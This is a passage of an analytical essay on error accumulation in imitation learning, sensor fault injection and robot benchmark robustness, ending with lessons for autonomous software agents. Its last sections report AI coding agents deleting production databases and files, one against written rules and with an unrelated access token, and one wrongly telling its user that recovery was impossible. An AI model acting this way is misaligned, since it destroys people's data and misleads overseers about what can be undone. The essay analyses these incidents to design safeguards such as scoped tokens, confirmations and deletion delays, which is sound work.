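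DAgger changes the limit to u·T·ε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate on the situations collected in all rounds, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within three steps, u is about 3, and for 400 steps the growing part of the limit is 1.2 instead of 160. This assumes that ε stays at one in 1,000, although the new situations may be harder to learn. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

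Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. With ordinary imitation, more laps by the human expert did not improve the steering, because the laps were very similar. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long. In a Super Mario game, ordinary imitation left the character stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped early and so never showed how to get free.

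DAgger requires letting a partly trained controller make mistakes. These are harmless in a game but could hurt people near a forklift, so training a controller for a real machine requires a simulator, a closed site or a person ready to take over. Researchers still use the method. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), for example, applies a variant called HG-DAgger.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

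The quadratic limit is based on counting mistakes, which makes sense when a controller chooses between a few options, such as pressing a button or not. A steering angle can take any value, so a network almost never matches the expert exactly and makes a small error at nearly every step. Whether these errors fade or grow then matters more than how many there are.

Suppose that each step adds an error of one millimetre and multiplies the existing error by a factor g:

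| Factor g | Error after 100 steps | Error after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| 1.05 | 2.6 m | 346 m |

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that exponential growth, as in the bottom row, can occur even when the machine is stable by itself and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two possible machines that look the same in the expert's recordings. Each machine settles down if left alone, and each has its own suitable expert. But any smooth, deterministic controller that imitates the expert closely enough will make at least one of them unstable. The controller's corrections then amplify its errors.

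In their simulation of a machine built to be difficult in this way, sending no commands at all led to larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate. In the end, doing nothing worked better than all the learned controllers tested.

The theorem proves that such machines exist, but not that most robots behave this way. Simple imitation works if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, and more complex controllers can avoid exponential error growth if the machine is stable. If the machine is inherently unstable, however, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can rule out exponential growth. For discrete choices, such as the next word in a text, Simchowitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which the growth is at most polynomial and can sometimes be eliminated with a suitable training method. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action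 Quantization* (2026) tries to use this advantage by dividing continuous actions into discrete steps, but this introduces a rounding error that has to be controlled.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that two common practices can prevent errors from growing exponentially. In action chunking, the network plans several actions at once and carries them out without using new readings in between. This works if the machine is stable by itself, because errors then fade before the network can amplify them. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each commanded position. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how such a controller's settings affect error growth. For machines that are unstable without an expert, Zhang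 and colleagues propose adding small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates the task. The recordings then show how to correct small deviations, without the repeated rounds that DAgger needs.

A robot trained on human demonstrations can do better when it acts on older observations. One way to do this is action chunking, in which the controller chooses several actions from a single observation. The usual explanation for its success is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with controllers that decide anew at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, controllers that used the current observation succeeded 69% of the time, chunking controllers 89% and delayed ones 94%. Making fewer decisions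 therefore can't be the main reason chunking helps on these tasks. Old observations help because they contain less of the controller's own accumulated error, and because human demonstrators often pause before changing direction, which a controller that uses only the current image cannot reproduce well.

Delay explains only part of the benefit of chunking. On a harder task that involved hanging up a tool, the success rate was 28% with the current observation, 52% with a fixed delay and 75% with chunking. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the rate to 72%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that chunking also works like an average over several predictors, each trained on observations of a different age.

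In the calculated worst case for smooth, predictable machines, a controller that uses the current state can multiply its initial error by about 2ᵀ over T steps. Chunking or a delay of k steps limits the factor to about (k + 1) raised to the power T/k. Ignoring constants, with 20 steps and a k of 5, the error grows by a factor of roughly a million in the first case and 1,300 in the second. The smaller factor requires the network to predict the expert's actions accurately over the whole delay.

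That requirement is easier to meet when a robot opens a drawer than when people walk around it. A robot that carries out eight actions at ten per second uses no new readings for 0.8 seconds, and at two metres per second it travels 1.6 metres in that time. If a person steps into its path during those 0.8 seconds, the readings it is acting on do not show them. Chunking can make the robot's movements more accurate but its reactions to people slower, unless a separate protective field can interrupt the chunk.

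Averaging errors also ignores their consequences. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a standard accuracy score counts a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as a missed vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. The paper proposes weighting errors by the effort needed to avoid a collision. A car travelling at ten metres per second must decelerate at 1 m/s² to stop within 50 metres, but at 5 m/s² to stop within 10 metres, which is hard braking even with no delay in reacting. Tests on recorded data can supply such weights, but they cannot show which errors a moving car would have corrected with its next reading.

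## Experiments with degraded sensor input

In fault injection, researchers blur, block, delay or shift a working machine's sensor data and measure what the machine does, to find out which errors it corrects while moving. Because they cause the fault themselves, they don't have to work out what went wrong, as an accident investigator does, and they can repeat the run without the fault.

### A real car with corrupted sensors

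Most fault injection takes place in simulators or on recorded data. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) instead tested a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street at 20 kilometres per hour. The street had bends but no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocked it. Software altered the sensor data before they reached the driving system, for instance by adding glare or blur to the camera image or removing points from the lidar cloud.

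The researchers tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other finds obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them with conventional software. The researchers applied each corruption to recorded sensor data and measured how much the steering commands or detected obstacles changed, then let the car drive with the same corruption.

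Performance on recordings predicted failures on the road poorly. For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failures on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean the corruptions ranked in the same order on both measures and 0 would mean the rankings were unrelated. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40. Randomly thinning the lidar points removed up to 35% of detections, but the car still completed its route. Adding uniform noise removed at most 10% of detections, yet the car hit an obstacle after a tenth of the route.

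The likely reason is that vehicles briefly disappeared from the data and then reappeared. A planner that receives a different set of obstacles every few frames may never settle on a path. Average detection rates don't show these brief disappearances, and on completed drives the system detected at least 94% of nearby vehicles. As in the calculations for clustered misses, the timing of missed detections can matter more than the percentage missed.

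The camera results were just as uneven. Simulated raindrops caused no failure, even at full strength. A filter that exaggerates fine detail led to a collision near the end of the route at full strength, although its average steering error on recordings was only an eighth of that produced by the raindrops.

The individual examples are weaker evidence than the correlations. The 119 drives covered nearly 60 kinds of corruption at several strengths, so most combinations were tested only once, which is too few times to distinguish the effect of a fault from bad luck. Each system also relied on a single type of sensor, so the experiment does not show how many of the failures a second type would have prevented.

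### Errors that a planner absorbs

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* bypasses the sensors and changes the output of perception directly. In its simulator, a car has to find a gap in the traffic on a cross street and drive through a junction without traffic lights. The experiment comprised 18,356 crossings, about half of them with an added error. The added errors raised the share of crossings that ended in a collision from a little over 1% to about 4%. They differed widely in their effects:

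| Error added to perception | Odds of a collision, relative to no added error | Average loss of distance to the nearest car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.2 times | 1.4 m |
| Coverage gap | 4.9 times | 1.9 m |
| Objects shifted in angle | 2.5 times | 1.7 m |
| False detection | 2.2 times | 1.6 m |
| Late data | 1.8 times | 1.1 m |
| Objects shifted in position | 1.5 times (could be chance) | 1.5 m |

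The planner tolerated many of the errors. A delay of 20 simulation cycles did not measurably change the odds of a collision, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled them. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% also had no clear effect on collisions, but at 50% the odds of a collision were 8.5 times the baseline.

The direction of an error mattered as much as its size. Rotating the perceived scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while rotating it to the left had no clear effect. Errors about the first car on the cross street multiplied the odds by six, but errors about the third car cut them to a quarter. The simulated traffic came from a fixed direction with fixed gaps, so some errors happened to send the car through at a safer moment. The ranking in the table could therefore change at another junction.

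The distances are harder to interpret. They shrank by about 1.6 metres when the probability of an error was 1% and by 1.5 metres when it was 25%. If the errors alone caused the decrease, more frequent errors should have shortened the distances further. The runs with and without errors may have differed in some other way, so the collision figures are safer to rely on.

### Robot arms and moved cameras

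A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Researchers often test such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of soup. Several models succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but under conditions that closely match their training. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing one condition at a time. The success rates of five of them were as follows:

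| Model | Standard test | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 1% | 4% | 4% | 19% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 60% | 37% | 86% | 77% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95% | 17% | 44% | 68% | 51% |
| π0 | 94% | 16% | 7% | 80% | 79% |
| UniVLA | 95% | 4% | 50% | 59% | 25% |

LIBERO-PRO, another 2025 extension of the same benchmark, also reported steep falls from high scores.

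A standard test can conceal the value of redundancy. Adding a camera on the arm's wrist raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by only two percentage points under normal conditions, but from 17% to 60% when the researchers moved the external camera. When they replaced the external camera's image with a black one, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both images black, success fell almost to zero.

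Only some of the camera changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are small. They turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, moved it up to twice as far away, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A careless worker might turn a camera by a few degrees but would be unlikely to swing it by 75. The averages in the table combine all three changes, so they are a poor measure of how well a robot would cope with a small knock.

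Real conditions can also change together, as when rain falls at night. If one change alone reduces success from 100% to 60% and another reduces it to 80%, both together would reduce it to 48% if their effects were independent. In 2,000 trials for each pair of changes, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than this kind of calculation predicts. Testing faults one at a time therefore overestimates how well a system will perform when they occur together.

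### Progress since 2025

Later models have raised the overall score on LIBERO-Plus, but several remain weak when the camera is moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall score of 87.8%, about two points above π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. Its model succeeded in 96% of attempts when the arm started in a different position, a test on which none of the original ten models did much better than 50%. When the camera was moved, it succeeded in only 61%, about 15 points below the best competitor.

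An overall score can hide a severe weakness to one kind of disturbance. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a new model ranked fourth of fourteen overall and had the best result under image noise, at 88%. When the camera moved, its success rate fell by 79 points to 10%. A buyer who compared only overall scores would not know that knocking the camera could disable the robot.

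Two approaches are promising. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) lets the model express movements in a frame of reference derived from its current observations instead of in fixed coordinates. This makes the same intended movement look more alike from different viewpoints, and the model succeeded 70% of the time with a moved camera. Fei and colleagues had already achieved a higher rate by retraining one version of OpenVLA-OFT with more than 20,000 additional successful demonstrations in varied scenes, which raised its success with a moved camera from 56% to 93%. However, the same software generated the new demonstrations and the test, so the gain shows that a model can learn to handle a kind of change it was trained on, but not that it will handle an unfamiliar one. Retraining raised success with a different starting position only from 22% to 30%.

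Scores from different studies may not be directly comparable, even on the same benchmark. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) switches off the wrist camera in all its tests, because that camera's unaffected view would mask the effect of moving the other one. This is a sound way to isolate the effect, but it produces lower scores than a robot using both cameras would get.

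These models turn images into movements in one step, so researchers cannot simply inspect what a model detected and check whether the plan followed from it. Fei and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing the task. When they added distracting objects, several models did almost as well as before, so these models could pick out the target. When they moved the target, success fell sharply, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach. When they named a different object in the instruction, success dropped almost to zero and the arm tended to fetch the original object, a problem that a sharper camera would not fix. The models' apparent tolerance of reworded instructions may therefore reflect how little they use the instructions.

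### Robots directed by language models

Some robots use a general-purpose language model to decide what to do next and a vision-language-action model to carry it out. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model alone, using a wheeled robot simple enough not to need the second model. The language model had to deliver butter in an office, and it could look at photos and a map, drive, turn, and exchange messages with people. The experiment did not degrade the sensors, so the failures show what goes wrong even with normal input.

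Six models attempted each task five times. Three people provided the baseline by steering the same robot remotely with the same tools.

| Task | Best result by any model | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
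| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its runs, compared with 95% for the human operators. Each model had 30 runs, so the 95% confidence interval around that 40% is about 25% to 58%, and the ranking of the leading models is uncertain. Much stronger models have since replaced all six, so the kinds of failure are more useful than the scores, which don't indicate what current models can do.

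Sharrock and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and listed misread images as a typical failure for only one of the six models, GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it turned too far while trying to get a better view, turned back too far, and gave up because it was lost. On the long route, models chose points along a straight line to the destination, ignoring walls that were on the map. Grok 4 announced a delivery and returned to its charger within six seconds, before anyone could have taken the butter. Better cameras would not have prevented the planned route through the walls or the early departure.

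Some failures do not fit neatly into either category. A model that drives to an empty desk may fail to notice in the photo that nobody is there, or it may notice but not treat this as a reason to ask where the person went. Both failures score 0%, but asking the model to describe the photo before it acts would distinguish them.

Errors of seeing and moving can also combine. The models often failed to tell stairs from a ramp. In one case, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them and warn people about them, but its imprecise control sent the robot over the edge. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, an account of the project on the forum LessWrong, also describes excessively large movements. Gathering more information is usually sensible for an uncertain machine, but here this required approaching the hazard.

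### Diagnosing a fault by predicting its effects

A machine that could identify a faulty sensor could stop relying on it. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the faulty sensor without needing a spare. The machine keeps a list of possible faults and predicts the results of a set of simple tests under each one. It then compares the predictions with the actual results and adjusts its estimate of how likely each fault is.

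The paper's example is a simulated spacecraft that observes an asteroid with one camera. The tests include counting the recognisable points in the image and measuring its sharpness. Suppose the computer assigns equal probabilities to a damaged lens and a dark patch of asteroid, and then the number of points drops. If a low count has a probability of 20% with a damaged lens and 60% over a dark patch, the probabilities become 25% for the damaged lens and 75% for the dark patch.

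The spacecraft can then turn its camera towards a sunlit area. Suppose the probability of a low count there is 80% if the lens is damaged and 10% if it is not. If the count stays low, the two explanations have weights of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, so the probability of a damaged lens rises from 25% to 73%. Han and colleagues' method searches for the movement that best distinguishes between the possible faults, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned course.

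One study simulated three faults: unwanted rotation, a broken lens and poor lighting. When the faults were severe, every method tested, including fixed thresholds, identified the correct fault within 0.4 seconds. When the faults were mild, only the method that chose its own movements identified all three. The version that only observed missed the rotation, and random movements did not help enough to identify all three.

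The method assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that it is on the list. It would label an unlisted fault as whichever listed fault fits best, and a common-cause failure could produce several faults at once. The predictions came from 30 simulated examples of each fault, so they also depend on the simulation. Considering several explanations would still have been an improvement for Schiaparelli, whose designers expected any disagreement between sensors to come from the radar. A spacecraft near an asteroid also has time to look around, whereas a car approaching a pedestrian may not.

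### Correcting perception while driving

A car can also act safely without knowing the cause of an error if it knows how large the error might be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tested this with a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering programs.

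The baseline separates perception errors from planning errors unusually well. The car completed all 54 scenarios safely when the simulator gave it the true positions. When it had to detect the vehicle and the lane with two neural networks, it completed the nine scenarios in clear weather but failed all 45 in rain and fog. The roads and steering programs were the same, so the perception errors must have caused the failures.

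To correct perception errors, Miao and colleagues collected about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated positions and trained a separate network on them. For any estimate, this network predicts a range of true positions that could have produced it. The car then acts on the most dangerous position in the range. If perception reports a vehicle 20 metres ahead and the range runs from 14 to 23 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 14 metres. This made 33 of the 45 failed scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average.

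Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe if its true position always lies within the predicted range and any action that is safe in the most dangerous position is also safe in every other one. In their test data, the range contained the true position only 91.2% of the time, and they attribute all 12 remaining failures to cases where it did not.

The other condition deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It is reasonable for distance, because braking for a vehicle at 14 metres is also safe if the vehicle is at 20, but not for steering. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the left edge is dangerous when the car is actually near the right one. The results also depended heavily on the steering program. With the same roads, weather and correction method, the car recovered in 6 of 15 scenarios with one program, 12 with another and all 15 with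 the third. Correcting perception was therefore not enough by itself, and the correction would have to be tested again with each new steering program.

Other researchers reduce the influence of bad data instead of correcting the resulting estimate. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate how reliable each part of a camera image or lidar scan is. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the car can discount that corner and keep using the rest. In simulated drives with a degraded camera, lidar or both, cars using this method completed more of their routes and committed fewer traffic violations than cars using the other methods tested.

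*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes a filter that rejects input that differs too much from the driving system's predictions. In three simulated driving tasks with glare, noise and blocked views, the filter delayed failure. But it could also reject evidence of a real hazard. A child who runs into the road differs from the predicted image, as a burst of noise does, so the filter needs some other way to tell them apart. Tests in which only the sensors fail would not show whether it has one.

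### Injected faults and real ones

Fault injection can show that a particular error causes a particular failure, because everything else stays the same, but it can't show whether machines encounter that error in use. Possenti and colleagues recently released software with 94 routines that imitate the symptoms of camera, lidar and radar faults. They note that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather, with few examples of failing hardware, poor calibration or faulty sensor software. Researchers therefore have little real data for checking how accurately a routine imitates a fault such as a failing laser.

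Realistic simulations can also be too slow for tests on a moving vehicle. Some of the detailed snow models that Lambertenghi and colleagues tried took more than 20 seconds to alter one lidar scan. The car needed a new scan every 0.2 seconds, so the researchers had to use a simpler imitation of snow on the road.

Imperfect imitations can still be useful for training. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their camera system on artificially corrupted images, then tested it with real mud on the windscreen, real raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The retrained system completed all 12 drives, while the original completed one. This is the best evidence here that artificial faults can prepare a machine for real ones, although the system was trained and tested on the same street. The retrained system had also learned from about twice as many images. Training another system on the same number of extra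 clean images would show how much of the improvement came from the corruption.

A test covers only the faults its designers thought to include. Delaying the sensor data might have exposed the weakness in Xiaomi's parking system, but only if an engineer had considered that an online service could supply the wrong time. The manufacturer of the unit that failed on Qantas Flight 72 had not listed repeated spikes as a possible fault, so a test based on its list would have missed them.

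Experiments also do not measure how often a fault occurs in everyday use, which is needed to calculate the risk. In the simulated junction, missed detections raised the collision rate from a little over 1% to about 6%. If such errors affected one crossing in 1,000, they would cause about five additional collisions per 100,000 crossings, but if they affected one in 100,000, they would cause about five per ten million. Only records from machines in everyday use can show which figure is closer, and the manufacturers hold most of them.

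## What the record implies for AI systems that act on their own

None of the evidence so far comes from AI that works only in software, so applying it there means arguing by analogy. An autonomous machine acts on an estimate of the world, the estimate can be wrong without any warning, and each action changes what the machine observes next. If a software system shares these features, the safeguards that could have prevented accidents with forklifts and robotaxis are worth trying on it. They may not work, though, because the reason a safeguard works in a machine may not apply in software.

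A software agent is an AI model that pursues a task by issuing commands to computers and reading the results. Command outputs, files and web pages take the place of sensor readings. After an agent issues a command to create a folder, its later commands assume that the folder exists. If it doesn't, the agent may get no error message, and every further command changes the files that it will read next. The premises therefore hold for software agents, but they would also hold for a thermostat, so each lesson needs to be tested separately.

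### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new one. The agent could not rename a folder from inside it, so it proposed to create the new folder and then move the files. According to a news report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the move commands destroyed all but one of the files. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its changes, but that failed too.

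According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when the destination folder does not exist. A hundred files moved to the same missing folder would all get the same name, and each would overwrite the one before.

This part of the story is doubtful. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and had used AI to help analyse the failure. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter reported that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name, and another that it asks before overwriting anything. A third said that one file with the new folder's name should have been left over, and that the commands' output showed none. But the commenters contradicted one another, and one claimed that Windows would have created the folder itself.

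The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the event to 21 July and links to Gupta's bug report and a transcript it calls "purported". The Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* also presents the story as Gupta's claim. Gupta's files probably disappeared, but nobody has established how.

Whichever account of the incident is correct, it matters that the agent moved the files without confirming that the new folder existed. It may not have been able to check, because the folder was supposed to be outside the project folder, and the agent said in its final message that its security settings prevented it from searching there. If that was accurate, the agent could move files to a place it couldn't observe. This is a coverage gap, and the agent should have left the files where they were.

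### A better-documented case from 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, gives a detailed timeline of his own accident. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform worked as if nothing existed and began to build everything again.

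The user noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then ran a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, on the grounds that this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one at a time.

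Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted a database with two and a half years of homework and projects, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, along with all the backups he could see. Amazon's cloud division found another that was hidden from him and restored it 24 hours later.

The missing state file led Terraform to create duplicates, which were a nuisance but easy to notice. The destruction came after the correct file had turned up, because the agent still acted as if the file described something else. If the agent had run the same destructive command with the first state file, it would have removed only the duplicates.

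Fortune (2026) also interviewed Grigorev, though the details rest on his own account. His account is more credible than most because he gives times, explains each step and takes the blame. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it, and that he had switched off the agent's requests for permission. The agent had advised him to keep the new project separate from the old one, but he combined them to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

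### Treat missing data as unknown

The Washington forklift treated an empty sensor field as a safe one, and Terraform treated a missing state file as a sign that the cloud was empty. Both assumptions are usually correct, because most empty sensor fields have nobody standing beside them and a new project has no state file until something is built. A rule that is right nearly every time is hard to question, and this is the best argument for treating missing data as unknown whenever a mistake would do serious damage.

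Many software commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent that treated missing output as a possible failure every time would never finish. But most commands also return a number, with zero meaning success, and an agent can read that number instead of inferring success from a lack of error messages. It can also look at the result. If a task takes 200 commands and each check takes two seconds, checking everything adds less than seven minutes. Checking only the steps that later commands depend on would take even less time.

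The rule also doesn't cover what to do next. A vehicle can wait when it can't tell whether its path is clear, but an agent that can't tell whether a database exists has to ask a person or query the cloud provider. In Grigorev's case the query would have been enough, because the provider's list of resources didn't depend on which laptop he was using.

### Give the stop to a check with its own information

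On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in a post the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system when it ran into a mismatch between two credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token from an unrelated file.

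The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested. Afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weaker evidence than flight recorder data. A model asked why it did something can reread the conversation and produce a plausible account, and it may have no better access to the cause than the user has. Here the guess at least fits the events. If the guess caused the deletion, the written rule depended on the same mistaken estimate as the action, much like a collision monitor that gets its distances from the same shifted camera as the planner.

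A token that Railway accepted only for the test copy would have blocked the request despite the agent's mistaken assumption. Crane wrote that such tokens did not exist and that every token gave full control. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. The two accounts partly concern different limits. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do, so that a token for managing web addresses couldn't delete data.

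Independent checks don't take an action's purpose into account, so they can block actions the user wants. Grigorev wanted to delete some resources, and a lock on all deletions would have blocked those deletions too. He would have had to remove the lock, perhaps for everything at once. Checks also don't protect against actions taken through routes they don't cover. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which had no delay.

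A human reviewer's check can also fail to be independent. Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he judged it by the agent's explanation, so his approval added little. A list of what the command was about to delete would have let him judge it without relying on that explanation.

### Reduce speed or authority as uncertainty rises

In a case reported in September 2026, an agent rebuilding a test environment treated Windows junctions, which are links to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed them into live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those in under two minutes, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. At that rate, at least 400 files a second, a person who needed five seconds to notice and react would have lost 2,000 files. If the software had paused for a check after every 1,000 deletions,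 the loss could have been limited to 1,000 files, about 2% of the total.

But such a limit would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything. Slowing down also helps only if it produces new information in time. A Waymo car slowed for a flooded road and then drove in. For software, it is usually better to reduce the agent's authority, for example by removing its permission to delete but not its permission to read when it is in doubt.

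A rule that slows an agent when it judges itself uncertain would not have applied in any of these cases, because no agent treated itself as uncertain before the damage. The trigger has to be something that ordinary software can observe, such as a changed state file or a token the agent has never used before. These signals are crude and will sometimes slow an agent that is doing nothing wrong, which is acceptable if the slower mode still lets most of the work continue.

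### Confirm before irreversible steps

Crane's first demand was that deleting a volume should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one by text message. This is the obvious defence against a single destructive command. Claude Code already lets users decide which actions need their approval, but some prefer to let it run without asking because answering constant questions takes time, as Fortune reports.

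Users' impatience with confirmations is reasonable. The main weakness of confirmations is that users are less likely to read each one when there are many. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 would cause a disaster. That request arrives after about 50 days, when the user has approved almost 10,000 harmless ones. If the agent asks only about deletions, and there are four a day, the dangerous request is one of about 200, and the user is much more likely to read it.

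This requires knowing which steps are irreversible, and a command's name doesn't always show this. Moving a file sounds harmless but can be irreversible. On Railway, deleting a volume was reversible from the dashboard but permanent through the programming interface. Another customer lost a volume that way on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and had no grace period. The documentation was accurate on this point, but it did not prevent either loss.

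After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). A delay is better than a confirmation because it works even if nobody was paying attention during the deletion.

A two-day undo period helps only if somebody notices the loss within that time, and it can't take back an email or make leaked data secret again.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also recovered PocketOS's data. By then, Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records and emails.

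### Judge the fallback as carefully as the task

Cruise's robotaxi did its worst damage during a manoeuvre meant to make the scene safe. The software cases look similar. Grigorev's agent was cleaning up after an interrupted command, and the agent at PocketOS was fixing a credential problem. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that a Replit agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes in July 2025. Its queries had come back empty, so it may have been trying to repair what looked like a fault.

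As with robot maintenance, nobody has published how much time agents spend on repairs, so these cases can't show that repairs are more dangerous than other work. There is still good reason to expect that they are, because a repair starts when the system is already in an unplanned state, and deleting the broken part is often the quickest way to clear an error message.

Agents can also misjudge whether recovery is possible. The Replit agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that it could not restore the database. He tried the rollback function anyway and it worked, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*. The software blogger Vanlightly concludes from this case and Gupta's that developers should treat recovery as central to an agent's design.

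Nobody can review every possible repair in advance, and a long list of approved fallbacks would itself need testing. Saving work frequently is simpler. A commenter in the discussion on frontpage described how Claude deleted a source file by mistake, noticed, and ran an undo command. It was the wrong command for the purpose, but it worked because the user had told Claude to save a version after every step, so recovery did not depend on Claude choosing the right command.

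### Many copies of one model

Xiaomi's cars failed together because they shared an online service. Agents share more than that, since thousands of companies may run the same model weights. In the same discussion, one user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had deleted a whole file when asked to remove one function, and another reported that it had done the same when asked to remove one test. People who have seen such mistakes are more likely to join the discussion, so these reports don't show how often the mistakes happen. But they do suggest that the model was at fault, rather than one user's setup.

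Failures with a shared cause can have much worse consequences than independent ones, even when the average loss is the same. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent with a one-in-10,000 chance per day of deleting the company's database. If the failures are independent, about one company a day loses its data, and support engineers can spend the night on each case, as they did for Grigorev. If every failure instead comes from a shared trigger, such as a changed command that all copies misread, then about once every 27 years on average, all 10,000 companies lose their data and need support on the same day.

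Copies of a model do not all act alike, because they receive different instructions and files and their outputs partly depend on chance. But they still share some misjudgements, which weakens the popular idea of having one copy check another. As with two sensor channels that fail together, the second copy can't catch the misjudgements it shares with the first. A different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and a plain list of protected databases may help more.

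Sharing has an advantage too. A developer who corrects the model corrects it for everyone, while each warehouse has to train its own workers.

### Where the analogy breaks

Standing still is often safe for a vehicle, but software may have no equivalent. Grigorev stopped Terraform as soon as he saw the problem, which left a half-built set of duplicates that somebody had to remove. An agent that stops halfway through converting a database can leave it unreadable by both the old program and the new one. Database transactions partly solve this by applying a group of changes completely or not at all, but they cannot undo a payment that another bank has already processed.

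Software is safer than a vehicle in another respect, because an engineer can rehearse a deletion on a copy of the database. Grigorev now has a copy of his database built every night from the latest backup, and a small program queries the copy to check that the backup works.

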